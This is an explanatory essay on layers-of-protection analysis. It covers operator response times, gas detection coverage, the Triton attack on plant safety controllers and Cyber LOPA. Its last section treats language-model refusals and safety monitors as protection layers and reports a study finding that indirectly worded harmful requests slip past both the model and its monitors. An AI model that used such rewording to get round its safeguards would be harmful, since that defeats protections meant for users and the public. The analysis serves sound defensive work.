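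Even good data leave a wide range of plausible PFDs. Suppose the tank's operators complete ten timed drills with a median of about eight minutes, and the analyst knows that the standard deviation is exactly 0.6. The true median could plausibly be from 5.5 to 11.6 minutes. With 20 minutes available, the PFD could then be from 0.11 to 0.26, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rate of 0.1. Recording the actual times is still much better than recording only whether each drill met the deadline. By the 3/n rule, ten drills without a late response would show only that the chance of lateness is probably below 0.3.

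Few sites seem to have even this much. Chambers says analysts rarely carry out a task analysis, a step-by-step description of what the operator does. Without one, they do not know which steps to time. He adds that some studies are done entirely at a desk. The company with the floating-roof tank did better because it timed its exercises, recorded the result, and planned to review it after any relevant change.

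Chambers also warns that concentrating on the probability of human error can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent it. The same applies to response time, which more timing data will not shorten. If walking to a distant valve takes five of the operator's eight minutes, a valve that the control room can close removes most of the delay. If the median response time falls to three minutes with the same spread, the PFD with ten minutes available drops from 0.42 to 0.12.

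## Gas detection on a process plant: safeguards that only reduce the harm

A gas detector can respond only after gas has escaped. On an oil platform or in a refinery, it signals a controller that can sound an alarm, close the valves on either side of the leak (isolation), vent the remaining gas to the flare and start a deluge of water over the area. If all of this works, the leak is smaller than it would have been. Engineers call this mitigation, as opposed to prevention, which stops an event from happening.

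The LOPA formula counts no harm when a layer works, so it cannot represent a safeguard that only makes an accident less severe. Bryan, Smith and Mitchell warn in *Performance-based Fire and Gas Systems Engineering Handbook* that people may still die when a gas detection system performs adequately. An analyst therefore needs to know how often the response succeeds and how much harm remains when it does.

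### Coverage, availability and mitigation

ISA, the automation society, covers these systems in its technical report TR84.00.07. In the current edition, ISA (2018) asks for three quantities:

- coverage, the share of leaks that the detectors can sense at all, even when they are working,
- availability, the chance that the equipment works when a leak occurs (one minus its average PFD),
- mitigation effectiveness, the chance that closing the valves or starting the deluge actually reduces the harm.

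The consultancy ABS Group, which applies the ISA method, multiplies them. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the system's effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. The response fails on the other 32% or so of leaks, so even if every success removed all the harm, the system would reduce the risk by a factor of only 3.2. LOPA normally requires a layer to reduce the risk by a factor of ten.

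The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so ISA notes that any coverage or effectiveness below 90% rules out a tenfold reduction. If all three factors are equal, each has to be about 0.965 to achieve one.

Better hardware does little for this system:

| Change | Effectiveness | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Availability raised from 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
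| Coverage raised from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Both | 0.85 | 6.5 |

The *Fire and Gas Systems Engineering Handbook* (2013), by the consultancy Kenexis, calls it a waste of resources to push the hardware beyond SIL 2, since coverage above 90% to 99% is not feasible for a general process area. Its example targets reduce risk by less than a factor of ten. For the most hazardous areas, it suggests 90% coverage and 95% availability, which gives a factor of 6.9 even if mitigation never fails. For the least hazardous, it suggests 60% coverage and 90% availability, which gives a factor of 2.2 on the same assumption.

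A tenfold reduction in risk is possible in favourable conditions. ABS Group's *How to Mitigate Risk with Fire and Gas Detection Mapping* describes an indoor plant whose owner had assumed a reduction of that size. The existing detectors covered 87% of the positions where a dangerous cloud could form, and the owner put availability at 0.95. ABS Group set the deluge's effectiveness to 1 because simulations suggested that it would suppress an explosion very well. These figures gave a risk reduction factor of 5.8. Adding four detectors raised the coverage to 97% and the factor to 12.7. The higher factor relies on a nearly perfect deluge, and would fall to 8 if the deluge were effective in 95% of cases.

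### How engineers calculate coverage

A gas detector that passes its tests can still miss a release. Wind can carry the gas away before it reaches the detector, and cold vapour from liquefied gas can spread along the floor below the detector. According to HSE's *Fire and Gas Detection*, gas detectors do not seem able to sense oil mist, although it ignites more easily than most hydrocarbon gases.

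Geographic coverage is the simpler of the two usual measures. Software places a hazard of fixed size, often a gas cloud 5 metres across, at many positions in a model of the plant and records where the detectors would sense it. It then produces a coloured map and a coverage percentage.

The 5 metres come from explosion experiments that HSE reviewed in 1993. Burning methane or propane clouds 6 metres across did not reach the flame speeds associated with damaging pressure, and oil companies chose a slightly smaller cloud to leave a margin. Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, use a simple version of the calculation in which one detector covers 25 square metres:

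coverage = number of detectors ÷ (floor area ÷ 25)

A deck of 20 by 30 metres needs 24 detectors for full coverage. If it has 15, plus a 20-metre infrared beam that counts as four, its coverage is 19/24, or 0.79. Overlapping detectors count for less, and a deck with a high ceiling needs more detectors than this two-dimensional calculation gives.

Coverage also depends on whether the signal is meant to raise an alarm or shut down the plant. Many plants shut down automatically only when at least two detectors respond, so that a single false alarm does not stop production. In an example map of fire detectors from Kenexis, two or more detectors cover 35% of the area, one covers 25%, and none covers the remaining 40%. Coverage is therefore 60% for an alarm, which needs only one detector, but 35% for an automatic shutdown.

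Scenario coverage accounts for where leaks are likely. The analyst models individual leaks, checks which ones the detectors would sense, and weights each by its frequency. Suppose a compressor seal leaks eight times in 1,000 years and two pipe joints leak once each. If the detectors can sense leaks from the seal and one joint, scenario coverage is 9/10, even if half the deck has no detector nearby.

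This measure is more informative but takes much more work, requiring from a hundred to ten thousand simulated leaks. Hilditch and McNay describe a study in which detectors positioned using 75% of the simulated leaks performed worse when tested on the other 25%. An analyst who uses the same leaks to place the detectors and to score them will therefore probably overestimate coverage.

### An event tree with a different harm on each branch

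The product of the three factors still treats a successful response as if it removed all the harm. An event tree can correct this, because each branch can end in a different amount of harm. Suppose a successful response leaves a tenth of the harm that the leak would otherwise have done:

| What happens | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detectors cannot sense the leak | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 |
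| They can, but the equipment fails | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.040 |
| The equipment works, but the action does not help | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.076 | 1 | 0.076 |
| The action reduces the harm | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.384 |

Expected harm falls to 0.38 of its original value, a reduction by a factor of 2.6. Assigning the system the usual PFD of 0.1 would understate the remaining harm by a factor of almost four.

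The correction is larger when a successful response prevents less of the harm. In an example tree from Kenexis, coverage is 0.85 and availability is 0.9, so the response works 76.5% of the time. This would reduce the risk by a factor of 4.3 if a working response prevented all the harm. But if the leak ignites at once, the fire kills two people when the system fails and one when it works. The expected number of deaths is then 0.765 × 1 + 0.235 × 2 = 1.235, compared with 2 without the system, which is a reduction by a factor of 1.6.

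A single figure for expected harm also combines accidents of different severity, but the company has to compare the frequency of each with the limit for that severity. If the leak in the first table occurs once in 100 years, the expected frequency is 0.0032 a year for the full accident and 0.0068 a year for the smaller one. Improving the system makes the full accident rarer and the smaller one more common, so a plant could meet the limit for the first and exceed the limit for the second.

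The tree can include a response that makes things worse, as starting the firewater pump probably did at Buncefield. HSE's *Prevention, Control and Mitigation of Explosions* says that engineers have long debated whether to start a deluge as soon as detectors sense gas. Water can weaken an explosion, but it can also get into electrical equipment and cause a spark. An analyst can give the spark its own branch and assign it more harm than if the deluge had stayed off.

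### What a slow response costs

A fixed tenth is too crude if the response can take anything from one minute to ten. For a steady leak:

mass released = leak rate × time to isolation

At a leak rate of 5 kilograms a second, a plant loses 300 kg if it isolates the leak in 60 seconds and 3,000 kg if it takes 600 seconds. A calculation that treats the safeguard as either working or failing would count both as successes.

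To compare speed with reliability, suppose that the detectors cover 80% of leaks, and that when the system fails or cannot sense the leak, someone notices it and stops it after 30 minutes. The plant then loses 9,000 kg. The time to isolation now takes the place of mitigation effectiveness:

| Availability | Time to isolation | Average mass released |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 seconds | 4,440 kg |
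| 0.99 | 600 seconds | 4,250 kg |
| 0.95 | 60 seconds | 2,390 kg |
| 0.90 | 60 seconds | 2,740 kg |

Raising availability from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the average release by 4%, while isolating the leak in 60 seconds instead of 600 reduces it by 46%. The fast system is still much better when its availability is only 0.90, so a plant that has to choose between a more reliable valve and a faster one should choose the faster one here. With the faster valve, about 90% of the gas still released comes from leaks that the system missed or failed to stop, so the next improvement should be better coverage. Raising coverage to 0.95 would cut the average release to about 1,150 kg.

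After the isolation valves close, the gas trapped between them can still escape through the leak. If the isolated section holds 500 kg, the two releases become 800 kg and 3,500 kg, so the slow response releases 4.4 times as much gas as the fast one instead of ten times as much. Many plants therefore also vent the section to the flare. Designers can reduce the trapped mass by placing the valves closer together.

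Speed may matter even more for explosions. If the cloud has a 1% chance of igniting each minute and no gas disperses, an average of about 1.5 kg burns before isolation with the 60-second response and 140 kg with the 600-second one. These averages include the many leaks that never ignite. The difference is almost a hundredfold because a longer leak is more likely to ignite and has a bigger cloud when it does. But wind dilutes the cloud until it stops growing, and gas that has already escaped can ignite after the valves close, so the true advantage of the faster response is probably smaller.

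A plant that already has a grid of gas detectors 5 metres apart may save more time by closing the valves automatically than by adding detectors. HSE describes large-scale experiments, completed in 2000, on high-pressure leaks in naturally ventilated offshore modules. A 5-metre grid worked well where a cloud formed. Halving the spacing sped up detection only slightly and required many more detectors, while doubling it caused long delays.

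In the same experiments, detectors were slow to sense small or slowly growing clouds and sometimes missed them. HSE says there is little information on how well detectors sense leaks below 1 kg a second, although these can become significant over time. A leak of 0.5 kg a second releases 3,000 kg in 100 minutes, as much as the larger leak releases in 10 minutes.

### How many real leaks the detectors catch

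British offshore operators report their leaks under a scheme that began after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended collecting the data, according to HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system*. An early HSE analysis of eight years of reports put the effective detection rate at about 60%. ISA adds that there were often long delays in detection, which made the consequences worse than expected.

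Hilditch and McNay analysed a longer period, from October 1992 to December 2015, and counted how many gas releases the fixed detectors had caught:

| Severity | Releases | Caught by fixed detectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 152 | 97 | 64% |
| Significant | 1,409 | 770 | 55% |
| Minor | 1,058 | 482 | 46% |
| All | 2,619 | 1,349 | 52% |

Performance got worse over the period. Detectors caught about 70% of significant releases in 1993 but averaged about 50% over the last 15 years.

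Small leaks, which the detectors are not meant to catch, seem to explain little of the low rate, though people in the industry often blame them. Excluding minor releases raises the rate in the table only from 51.5% to 55.5%, and the detectors missed more than a third of the major releases. Hilditch and McNay also looked for signs that workers had noticed most of the leaks not found by detectors first, and saw none in a preliminary review.

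They think the detectors' positions may partly explain this. When researchers applied a 5-metre grid to data from the offshore module experiments, the grid detected 62 of 64 releases. But few platforms seem to have such a grid. Hilditch and McNay examined detector layouts for 27 areas on 18 British platforms. Only 12 followed the target-cloud approach, and only five of those reached 80% coverage. Many layouts had detectors right beside the equipment, where a narrow high-pressure jet might pass them before it spreads. The comparison with the experiments is not entirely fair, since most of the test releases were large and conditions offshore can be windier.

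The field data also have weaknesses. They omit leaks that neither people nor detectors noticed, so the true detection rate may be lower. The trade body OEUK (2026) describes reportable releases as including those that cause a fire or explosion, or that require action to prevent or limit one. But some of the leaks the detectors missed may have dispersed before they became dangerous. Oddly, almost all the significant releases that detectors caught lasted more than 90 minutes, while most of those they missed were shorter. Hilditch and McNay suspect that reporting practices may have affected the figures. HSE has since changed some of the categories for recording detection, which makes later years harder to compare.

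Despite these doubts, the data are a reason to distrust a coverage of 0.8 based only on a drawing. If the detectors catch 55.5% of leaks and the rest of the event tree stays the same, expected harm falls by a factor of only 1.7. This factor may be slightly too low, because the field rate already accounts for leaks missed by broken detectors, and the 0.95 for availability counts some of those misses again.

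### Whether gas detection should earn credit in a LOPA

Engineers disagree about whether a LOPA should count these systems as protection layers. ISA says credit for them is often difficult to justify with a simplified method such as LOPA. One reason is that their success depends heavily on the scenario. Another is that LOPA starts from a known cause, such as a failed control loop, whereas gas detection mostly guards against leaks from corroded pipes, worn seals and loose joints, often with no specific cause identified.

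Kenexis analyzes gas detection separately from LOPA. It assumes that a LOPA has already dealt with the known causes through prevention, and that gas detection handles the remaining risk. It takes leak frequencies from historical records, such as HSE's offshore data, and calculates the benefit of detection with an event tree.

Others think the systems can earn credit if engineers design them properly. *Designing effective detection and mitigation system* argues that sites cannot claim credit because they place their detectors by experience and rules of thumb, and proposes the ISA method instead. The IEC's definition of a protection layer includes mitigation, and ISA does not forbid credit. ISA says a system claimed to reduce risk by up to tenfold should follow its standard for safety alarms and interlocks, and a system claimed to reduce risk further should also meet the full standard for automatic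 shutdown systems.

Credit is easiest to justify where the hazard is narrow and well understood, as in ABS Group's indoor plant. That analysis covered one kind of explosion, a cloud of known size and a deluge that the consultants had simulated. For an open platform, tenfold credit is very hard to defend against the field data. Giving no credit there makes a LOPA only slightly less accurate, because a factor of 2.6 is well within the tenfold uncertainty of a typical LOPA input.

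However, a site that claims no risk reduction from its gas detectors may never find out that they would miss half its leaks. According to ISA, a system with no claimed risk reduction only has to follow the applicable local standards, and traditional fire and gas codes do not require anyone to measure coverage.

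## The Triton attack: layers facing a deliberate attacker

In 2017, intruders put malicious software on the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They were choosing which safeguard would fail, whereas the gauge at Buncefield stuck by accident, and an analyst could have counted how often it did so.

### Two unexplained shutdowns

The controllers were Triconex units, made by the French company Schneider Electric, that ran the plant's automatic shutdown functions. The malware, now called Triton, was meant to make the controllers stop working or act unsafely, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The FBI attributes it to a Russian state research institute. American prosecutors have charged one of the institute's employees, but the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian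 Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* notes that an indictment is only an allegation.

In June 2017, a controller shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. E&E News, which identifies the site as the Petro Rabigh complex, reports that Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two shutdown systems tripped while the control room staff saw nothing wrong. This time investigators also searched the plant's networks and found the malware, which had reached at least six controllers. The plant was offline for more than a week.

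Bugs in Triton caused an anomaly, and several controllers detected it and put the plant into a safe state. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider's Andrew Kling says the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not tripped.

The FBI calls Triton the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition. The possible results included an explosion or a release of toxic gas, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents*.

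The controllers shut the plant down as designed, as experts quoted in Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* stress. But they were responding to the intruders' programming mistake, which better-tested malware might have avoided, so the shutdown is weak evidence that the controllers would have worked in an emergency.

### When someone chooses the failure

LOPA assumes that demands on a layer arrive independently of whether the layer is working. The intruders had also breached the plant's control system, which came from a different vendor. Someone who can reprogram both the control and safety systems can push the plant into a dangerous state and prevent the shutdown. Because the same operation causes the initiating event and disables the layer, the event's frequency and the layer's probability of failure can no longer be multiplied as if they were independent.

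With a deliberate attacker, the frequency and the PFD are also no longer properties of the equipment. Triton was written for one controller model running particular firmware, so its development raised the PFD of those controllers even though nothing in them had worn out. Schneider fixed the vulnerability in a version released in June 2018, but the FBI warns that older versions remain in use. After the August shutdown, the intruders got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

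An adaptive attacker studies the safeguards and looks for cases they all miss. Suppose one layer fails in 10% of situations and another, independently, in 1%. Both will fail on an average of one random demand in 1,000. An attacker who tries situations at random has a 63% chance of finding such a case within 1,000 attempts, and one who already knows where the gap is needs only one attempt. People who reword a request until an AI filter lets it through are doing the same kind of search. A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety against such an attacker, because the 3/n rule assumes that future demands will resemble past ones.

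An attacker can also exploit timing. A relief valve that technicians remove for one week a year has an average PFD of at least 0.019, but its PFD is 1 against an attacker who can choose to strike during that week.

### A compromise that reaches both layers

Suppose a plant's control system has a PFD of 0.1 and its shutdown function has a PFD of 0.01. Multiplying them gives 0.001. If there is also a 1% chance that a compromise has disabled both, the calculation becomes:

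chance that both fail = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

| Change | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0110 |
| Either device ten times more reliable | 0.0101 |
| Both devices ten times more reliable | 0.0100 |
| Chance of compromise cut to 0.1% | 0.0020 |

Purewal, in *Cyber Security*, describes a cyber attack as another potential common-cause failure. The arithmetic is like that of the beta factor for two relief valves. Better hardware barely reduces the risk because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it.

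The comparison no longer holds when the attacker also creates the demand. Suppose a compromise happens once in 100 years and lasts a year, so that both layers are disabled 1% of the time. With 0.1 ordinary demands a year, the residual frequency is 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.0011 per year. But if the attacker uses each compromise to cause an accident, the frequency is at least 0.01 per year, about nine times higher. Reducing equipment faults that start accidents would hardly change this frequency.

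### Cyber LOPA

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, add compromise to the ordinary formula. In their version, the control system and the shutdown system can each suffer a physical failure or a security failure, meaning a successful attack. They treat physical failures as independent, since plants normally give the two systems separate sensors, processors and valves. Security failures are not independent, because the systems often exchange data over a link. Four probabilities describe them:

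- c, that attackers compromise the control system directly,
- s, that they compromise the shutdown system directly,
- p, that they get from a compromised control system into the shutdown system,
- q, that they get from a compromised shutdown system into the control system.

Either system can therefore fall directly or through the other:

chance that both are compromised = cs + cp + sq − cs(p + q)

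The last term removes double counting. In the paper's example, c is 0.033 and q is 0.28, and the first design's targets are 0.003 for s and 0.0426 for p. The chance that both systems are compromised is then 0.0023. Multiplying each system's overall chance of compromise (0.034 and 0.0044) would give 0.00015, about a sixteenth of that figure.

This joint probability goes into a longer version of the LOPA formula:

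residual frequency = (other demands + attacks) × P(both systems fail) + control system breakdowns × P(shutdown system fails)

"Fail" here covers both physical and security failures. If the control system breaks down, only the shutdown system must also fail for an accident to occur, so this case has its own term. Each frequency counts only the events that the other layers do not stop.

The example is a reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people, with a tolerable frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year. The dike fails with a probability of 0.01 and people fail to intervene with a probability of 0.1. After these and a safety procedure that covers some of the causes, the frequencies are 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for other demands, 10⁻⁵ for attacks and 10⁻⁴ for control system breakdowns. Tantawy and colleagues then solve for the highest physical PFD that the shutdown function may have:

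| Assumption | s | p | Required PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LOPA | ignored | ignored | 0.0088 | 113 |
| Shutdown system perfectly secure | 0 | 0 | 0.0085 | 117 |
| First design | 0.003 | 0.0426 | 0.0020 | 500 |
| Revised design | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.00154 | about 650 |

The revised figures come from a hypothetical security review of the finished design. The design's hardware achieves a risk reduction factor of 600, which would have been enough for the original security figures but not for the revised ones, so the engineers have to improve the hardware. Every row of the table is in the SIL 2 band, so a company that specified only the SIL would not notice the difference.

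In the first design, attacks account for over three-quarters of the residual frequency. If s rises above 0.0067, the shutdown function misses the target even if its hardware never fails.

### How far the result depends on a guess

Keeping p at 0.0426 and changing s by a thousandth at a time gives:

| Chance of direct compromise (s) | Required PFD | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0033 | SIL 2 |
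| 0.003 | 0.0020 | SIL 2 |
| 0.004 | 0.0007 | SIL 3 |
| 0.005 | No PFD is low enough | None |

Nobody can estimate s that precisely. For the control system, Tantawy and colleagues used their own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities to assign round probabilities, such as 0.1 and 0.5, to individual steps of an attack. They present the numbers as illustrations and acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such probabilities mean much.

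The formula may also understate the risk in the scenario that matters most, where the attack itself starts the accident. It multiplies the frequency of attacks by the chance that both systems fail, about 0.003, as if the control system might still be working. But the paper's LOPA table treats the control system as already lost in that scenario. The right multiplier would then be the chance that the shutdown system fails given a compromised control system, about 0.07. This raises the contribution of attacks from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year and puts the first design well over its target. The formula is more reasonable elsewhere in the paper, where it is applied to attackers who have only reached the control network. But the 0.1 for human intervention still looks optimistic, since the operators in Saudi Arabia saw nothing wrong.

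### Whether to estimate the chance of an attack

Tantawy and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access to each network and their working hours. They concede that the rate of outsider attacks cannot be estimated accurately, because it depends on how well known the company is and whether attacks in its country are increasing, both of which can change quickly. Last year's attack rate, unlike a relief valve's failure rate, is therefore not usually a fair guide to next year's.

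Analysts can also do without the probability. In a method that ISA (2016) describes, the analyst takes each scenario from the hazard study and checks whether an attacker could cause it through the control system and also disable every safeguard. If there is even one safeguard the attacker could not disable, the analyst moves on to the next scenario. Otherwise, the severity of the harm determines how much security the system needs. IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment for shutdown systems, and the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World* describes a procedure that includes the same check.

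This method in effect assumes that an attacker will succeed against anything programmable. An analyst cannot make a scenario pass by choosing a smaller attack rate, and another engineer can check the answer against the plant's drawings. An analyst using the method before 2017 would not have had to guess whether a foreign research institute would be interested in a particular Saudi plant. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) explores a safety margin against attack, which would fall between a probability and a yes-or-no answer, but notes that no operational version exists yet.

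The case for keeping a numerical estimate is that it helps a plant with forty vulnerable scenarios decide which to fix first, since severity alone may not settle that. Leaving attacks out of the calculation still assumes a probability for them, because ordinary LOPA gets its 0.0088 by setting that probability to zero. A numerical estimate also shows when spending on more reliable hardware would be wasted.

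The most defensible number is probably the highest chance of a successful attack that the design can tolerate, which is 0.0067 if the other inputs are right. This figure does not predict how often anyone will compromise the reactor's shutdown system directly. By the 3/n rule, showing that the true chance is lower would take about 450 independent attack trials without a success. No plant is likely to run that many, and the testers would not be a representative sample of real attackers. A company whose design needs such a low probability therefore has a good reason to change the design.

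### Separate networks and relief valves

The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks, with a one-way gateway for any application that needs their data. It also recommends locked cabinets and an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is in the position that allows reprogramming. According to Control Engineering, staff at the Saudi plant had left cabinets unlocked and the key in that position while the controller was running. The key was a simple physical safeguard that nobody was using, like the padlock on Buncefield's high-level switch.

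In Cyber LOPA, removing the link between the two systems sets p and q to zero. For the first design, the chance that both are compromised falls from 0.0023 to 0.0001, and the required PFD relaxes from 0.0020 to 0.0056. But the formula then treats direct attacks on the two systems as independent, which is doubtful when the same people carry out both. If the experience of breaking into the control system raised their chance of breaking into the shutdown system from 0.003 to 0.1, the chance that both are compromised would be 0.0033, higher than with the link in place.

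A relief valve has no software to compromise. Marszal, in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, gives other examples of layers that attackers cannot reprogram:

- piping that can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce,
- a relay that cuts the power to an overloaded motor,
- a copy of the shutdown function built from analogue electronics.

If a compromise defeats every programmable layer once in 100 years and the attacker then overpressures a vessel, a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 reduces the frequency of a rupture to 10⁻⁴ per year. If block valves raise the PFD to 0.1, the frequency is 10⁻³ per year. Either may be far above the tolerable frequency, so ISA's rule of moving on to the next scenario once one safeguard is beyond the attacker's reach is too lenient unless someone also checks that safeguard's PFD. The valve must also be large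 enough for anything the attacker could make the control system do, including causing several failures at once.

Some hazards have no such layer. A relief valve would not stop the reactor in the Cyber LOPA example from overflowing, and the only mechanical safeguard the example lists is the dike, which catches the liquid after it has spilled.

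## Filters in front of a language model

Every safeguard that can act before a user reads a language model's harmful answer is software, with no equivalent of a relief valve. Most of these safeguards either are language models or read the internal state of one. Multiplying their failure probabilities can badly underestimate the risk, even when nobody is attacking the safeguards. In a 2026 test of one model and one filter, nearly three times as many harmful requests got past both as the multiplication predicted.

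### The stack as a set of protection layers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the safeguards its members use against misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A typical stack has four:

| Safeguard | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The model answers |
| Request filter | A classifier scores the request | The filter lets it through |
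| Output filter | A classifier scores the answer as the model writes it | The harmful text reaches the user |
| Account review | Staff or software examine suspicious use later | The user carries on |

In LOPA terms, a harmful request is the demand and a layer's miss rate is its PFD. For trained refusal, the miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Account review usually comes after the user has the answer, so, like gas detection, it can only limit the harm.

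Many filters are smaller language models that score each request and block it if the score is above a threshold. Another kind, called a probe, needs less computation and uses the numbers that the protected model computes while it processes the text. It is doubtful that a probe counts as a separate layer under the rules for process plants, because it depends on the same model as the trained refusal, much as two alarms may depend on one tank gauge.

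A relief valve works until it breaks and then fails on every demand until someone repairs it, whereas a filter misses some requests even when nothing is broken. The filter's miss rate, which serves as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), is therefore an average over a particular mix of requests, and it changes when the mix does. Multiplying two filters' miss rates is sound only if the requests that get past the first filter are no harder than average for the second.

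### 647 requests in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested that condition with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each request into indirect, direct and blunt versions, which ask for the same thing and differ only in how openly they state the aim. The same model and a second one then checked every rewrite, and two people checked a sample.

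Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Seven monitors then scored the same requests. Four were text classifiers, two were probes, and one, Latent Guard, compares the model's internal state with its state on known harmful requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from public chat logs. For Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, the results were:

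| Wording | Model answers | Guard misses, all requests | Predicted leak | Guard misses, answered requests | Actual leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.6% | 85% | 45% | 96% | 50% |
| Direct | 11.0% | 23% | 2.5% | 65% | 7.1% |
| Blunt | 1.9% | 6% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.9% |

For directly worded requests, an analyst using LOPA would multiply the model's failure rate of 0.11 by the guard's 0.23 and expect 2.5% of the requests, or 16 of the 647, to get past both layers. But the guard mostly caught requests that the model would have refused anyway. It missed 65% of the 71 requests that the model answered, so 46 got through.

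The calculation is least accurate for blunt wording, where both layers appear most effective. The actual leak there is about eight times the prediction, although this rests on only 12 answered requests. The error is smaller for indirect wording because the guard already misses nearly everything, so its miss rate can hardly get worse.

The size of the error also depends on the filter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard misses 41% of all indirect requests and 45% of those the model answers, so multiplication is nearly right in that case. It misses 26% of all directly worded requests but 61% of those the model answers.

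### The conditional miss rate

The calculation needs each layer's conditional miss rate, which is its miss rate on only those cases that the earlier layers have already let through:

leak = P(model answers) × P(request filter misses, given that the model answers) × P(output filter misses, given that both have failed)

The order of the layers does not matter as long as each layer's rate is conditional on the layers before it in the calculation. To measure the request filter's rate, a tester runs the model without filters, collects the harmful requests it answers, and scores the filter on only those requests. Karne estimates that this takes a few thousand model responses and a judge to grade them.

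Each further layer is harder to measure because fewer cases reach it. By the 3/n rule, a tester can show that an output filter misses less than 10% of the cases that get past both the model and Llama Guard 3 if it is tested on 30 such cases and catches all 30. The direct requests produced 46 of these cases but the blunt requests produced only six, so a tester would need about 3,200 blunt requests to find 30.

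Wording acts as a common cause of both failures. Across equal numbers of the three versions, the model answers 22% of requests and Llama Guard 3 misses 38%. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted leak of 8%, but the actual leak is 19.5%. Multiplying separately for each wording and then averaging gives 16%, so differences in wording account for about two-thirds of the gap.

Karne examined the models' internal states to find out why. As the wording softens, the internal signal for harm weakens both in the protected model and in Qwen3Guard, another of the text classifiers. Karne then left the text unchanged and shifted Qwen3Guard's internal state in the direction that separates blunt requests from indirect ones. With this shift, Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect, while a shift computed from harmless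 requests raised the share to 96%. The guard seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm, though Karne tested only one guard this way and does not claim proof.

Karne graded the answers against the original requests to check whether indirect requests are just milder ones that the model is right to answer. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, two automatic graders both found a harmful answer for 297. Averaged over the four text classifiers, the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because the model answers milder topics while the guards flag severe ones. The gap appeared again with a second model, Qwen3-32B.

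Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to a real service. First, the model had eight chances to comply, so someone who asks once with direct wording would succeed less than 11% of the time. Second, all seven monitors judged only the request. An output filter might catch many of these leaks, since a softly worded question can still produce a plainly harmful answer.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

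Adding a second filter may reduce the remaining risk, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The false-alarm budget is the share of harmless requests that a developer allows the filters to block in total.

A filter's false-positive rate matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter misses 23% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it stops 77 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

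Karne tested pairs of monitors on the 344 requests that the model answers only in softer wording. The best pair was gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard, another text classifier. Except where the table says otherwise, a stack blocks a request if any of its monitors flags it:

| Arrangement | Harmless requests blocked | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| WildGuard alone | 1% | 177 |
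| Both, predicted by multiplying | 1.8% | 79 |
| Both, measured | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Both, stricter thresholds | 1% | 163 |
| Both, blocking on their average score | 1% | 133 |
| All seven monitors, stricter thresholds | 1% | 184 |

Multiplying the filters' miss rates predicts that the second filter will halve the misses. In practice the pair misses 108, and most of the improvement comes from blocking more harmless traffic, since gpt-oss-safeguard alone does nearly as well when it is allowed to block as much. When the pair can block no more than 1% of harmless traffic, each filter needs a stricter threshold, and together they do no better than the better one alone.

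Karne concludes that the monitors share a blind spot. For this pair, however, the budget is the larger problem. Even if their misses were independent at the stricter thresholds, the two monitors together would miss 149 of the 344 requests, only slightly fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard misses alone. The blind spot matters less here partly because all 344 requests already come from it, so it adds little correlation between the monitors' misses within the group.

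Averaging the scores works better than blocking on either, but it beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

Process plants have the same problem with spurious shutdowns. If either of two sensors can shut down a plant, spurious shutdowns happen about twice as often as with one sensor. If both must signal before the plant shuts down, spurious shutdowns become rare, but one dead sensor is enough to prevent a necessary shutdown.

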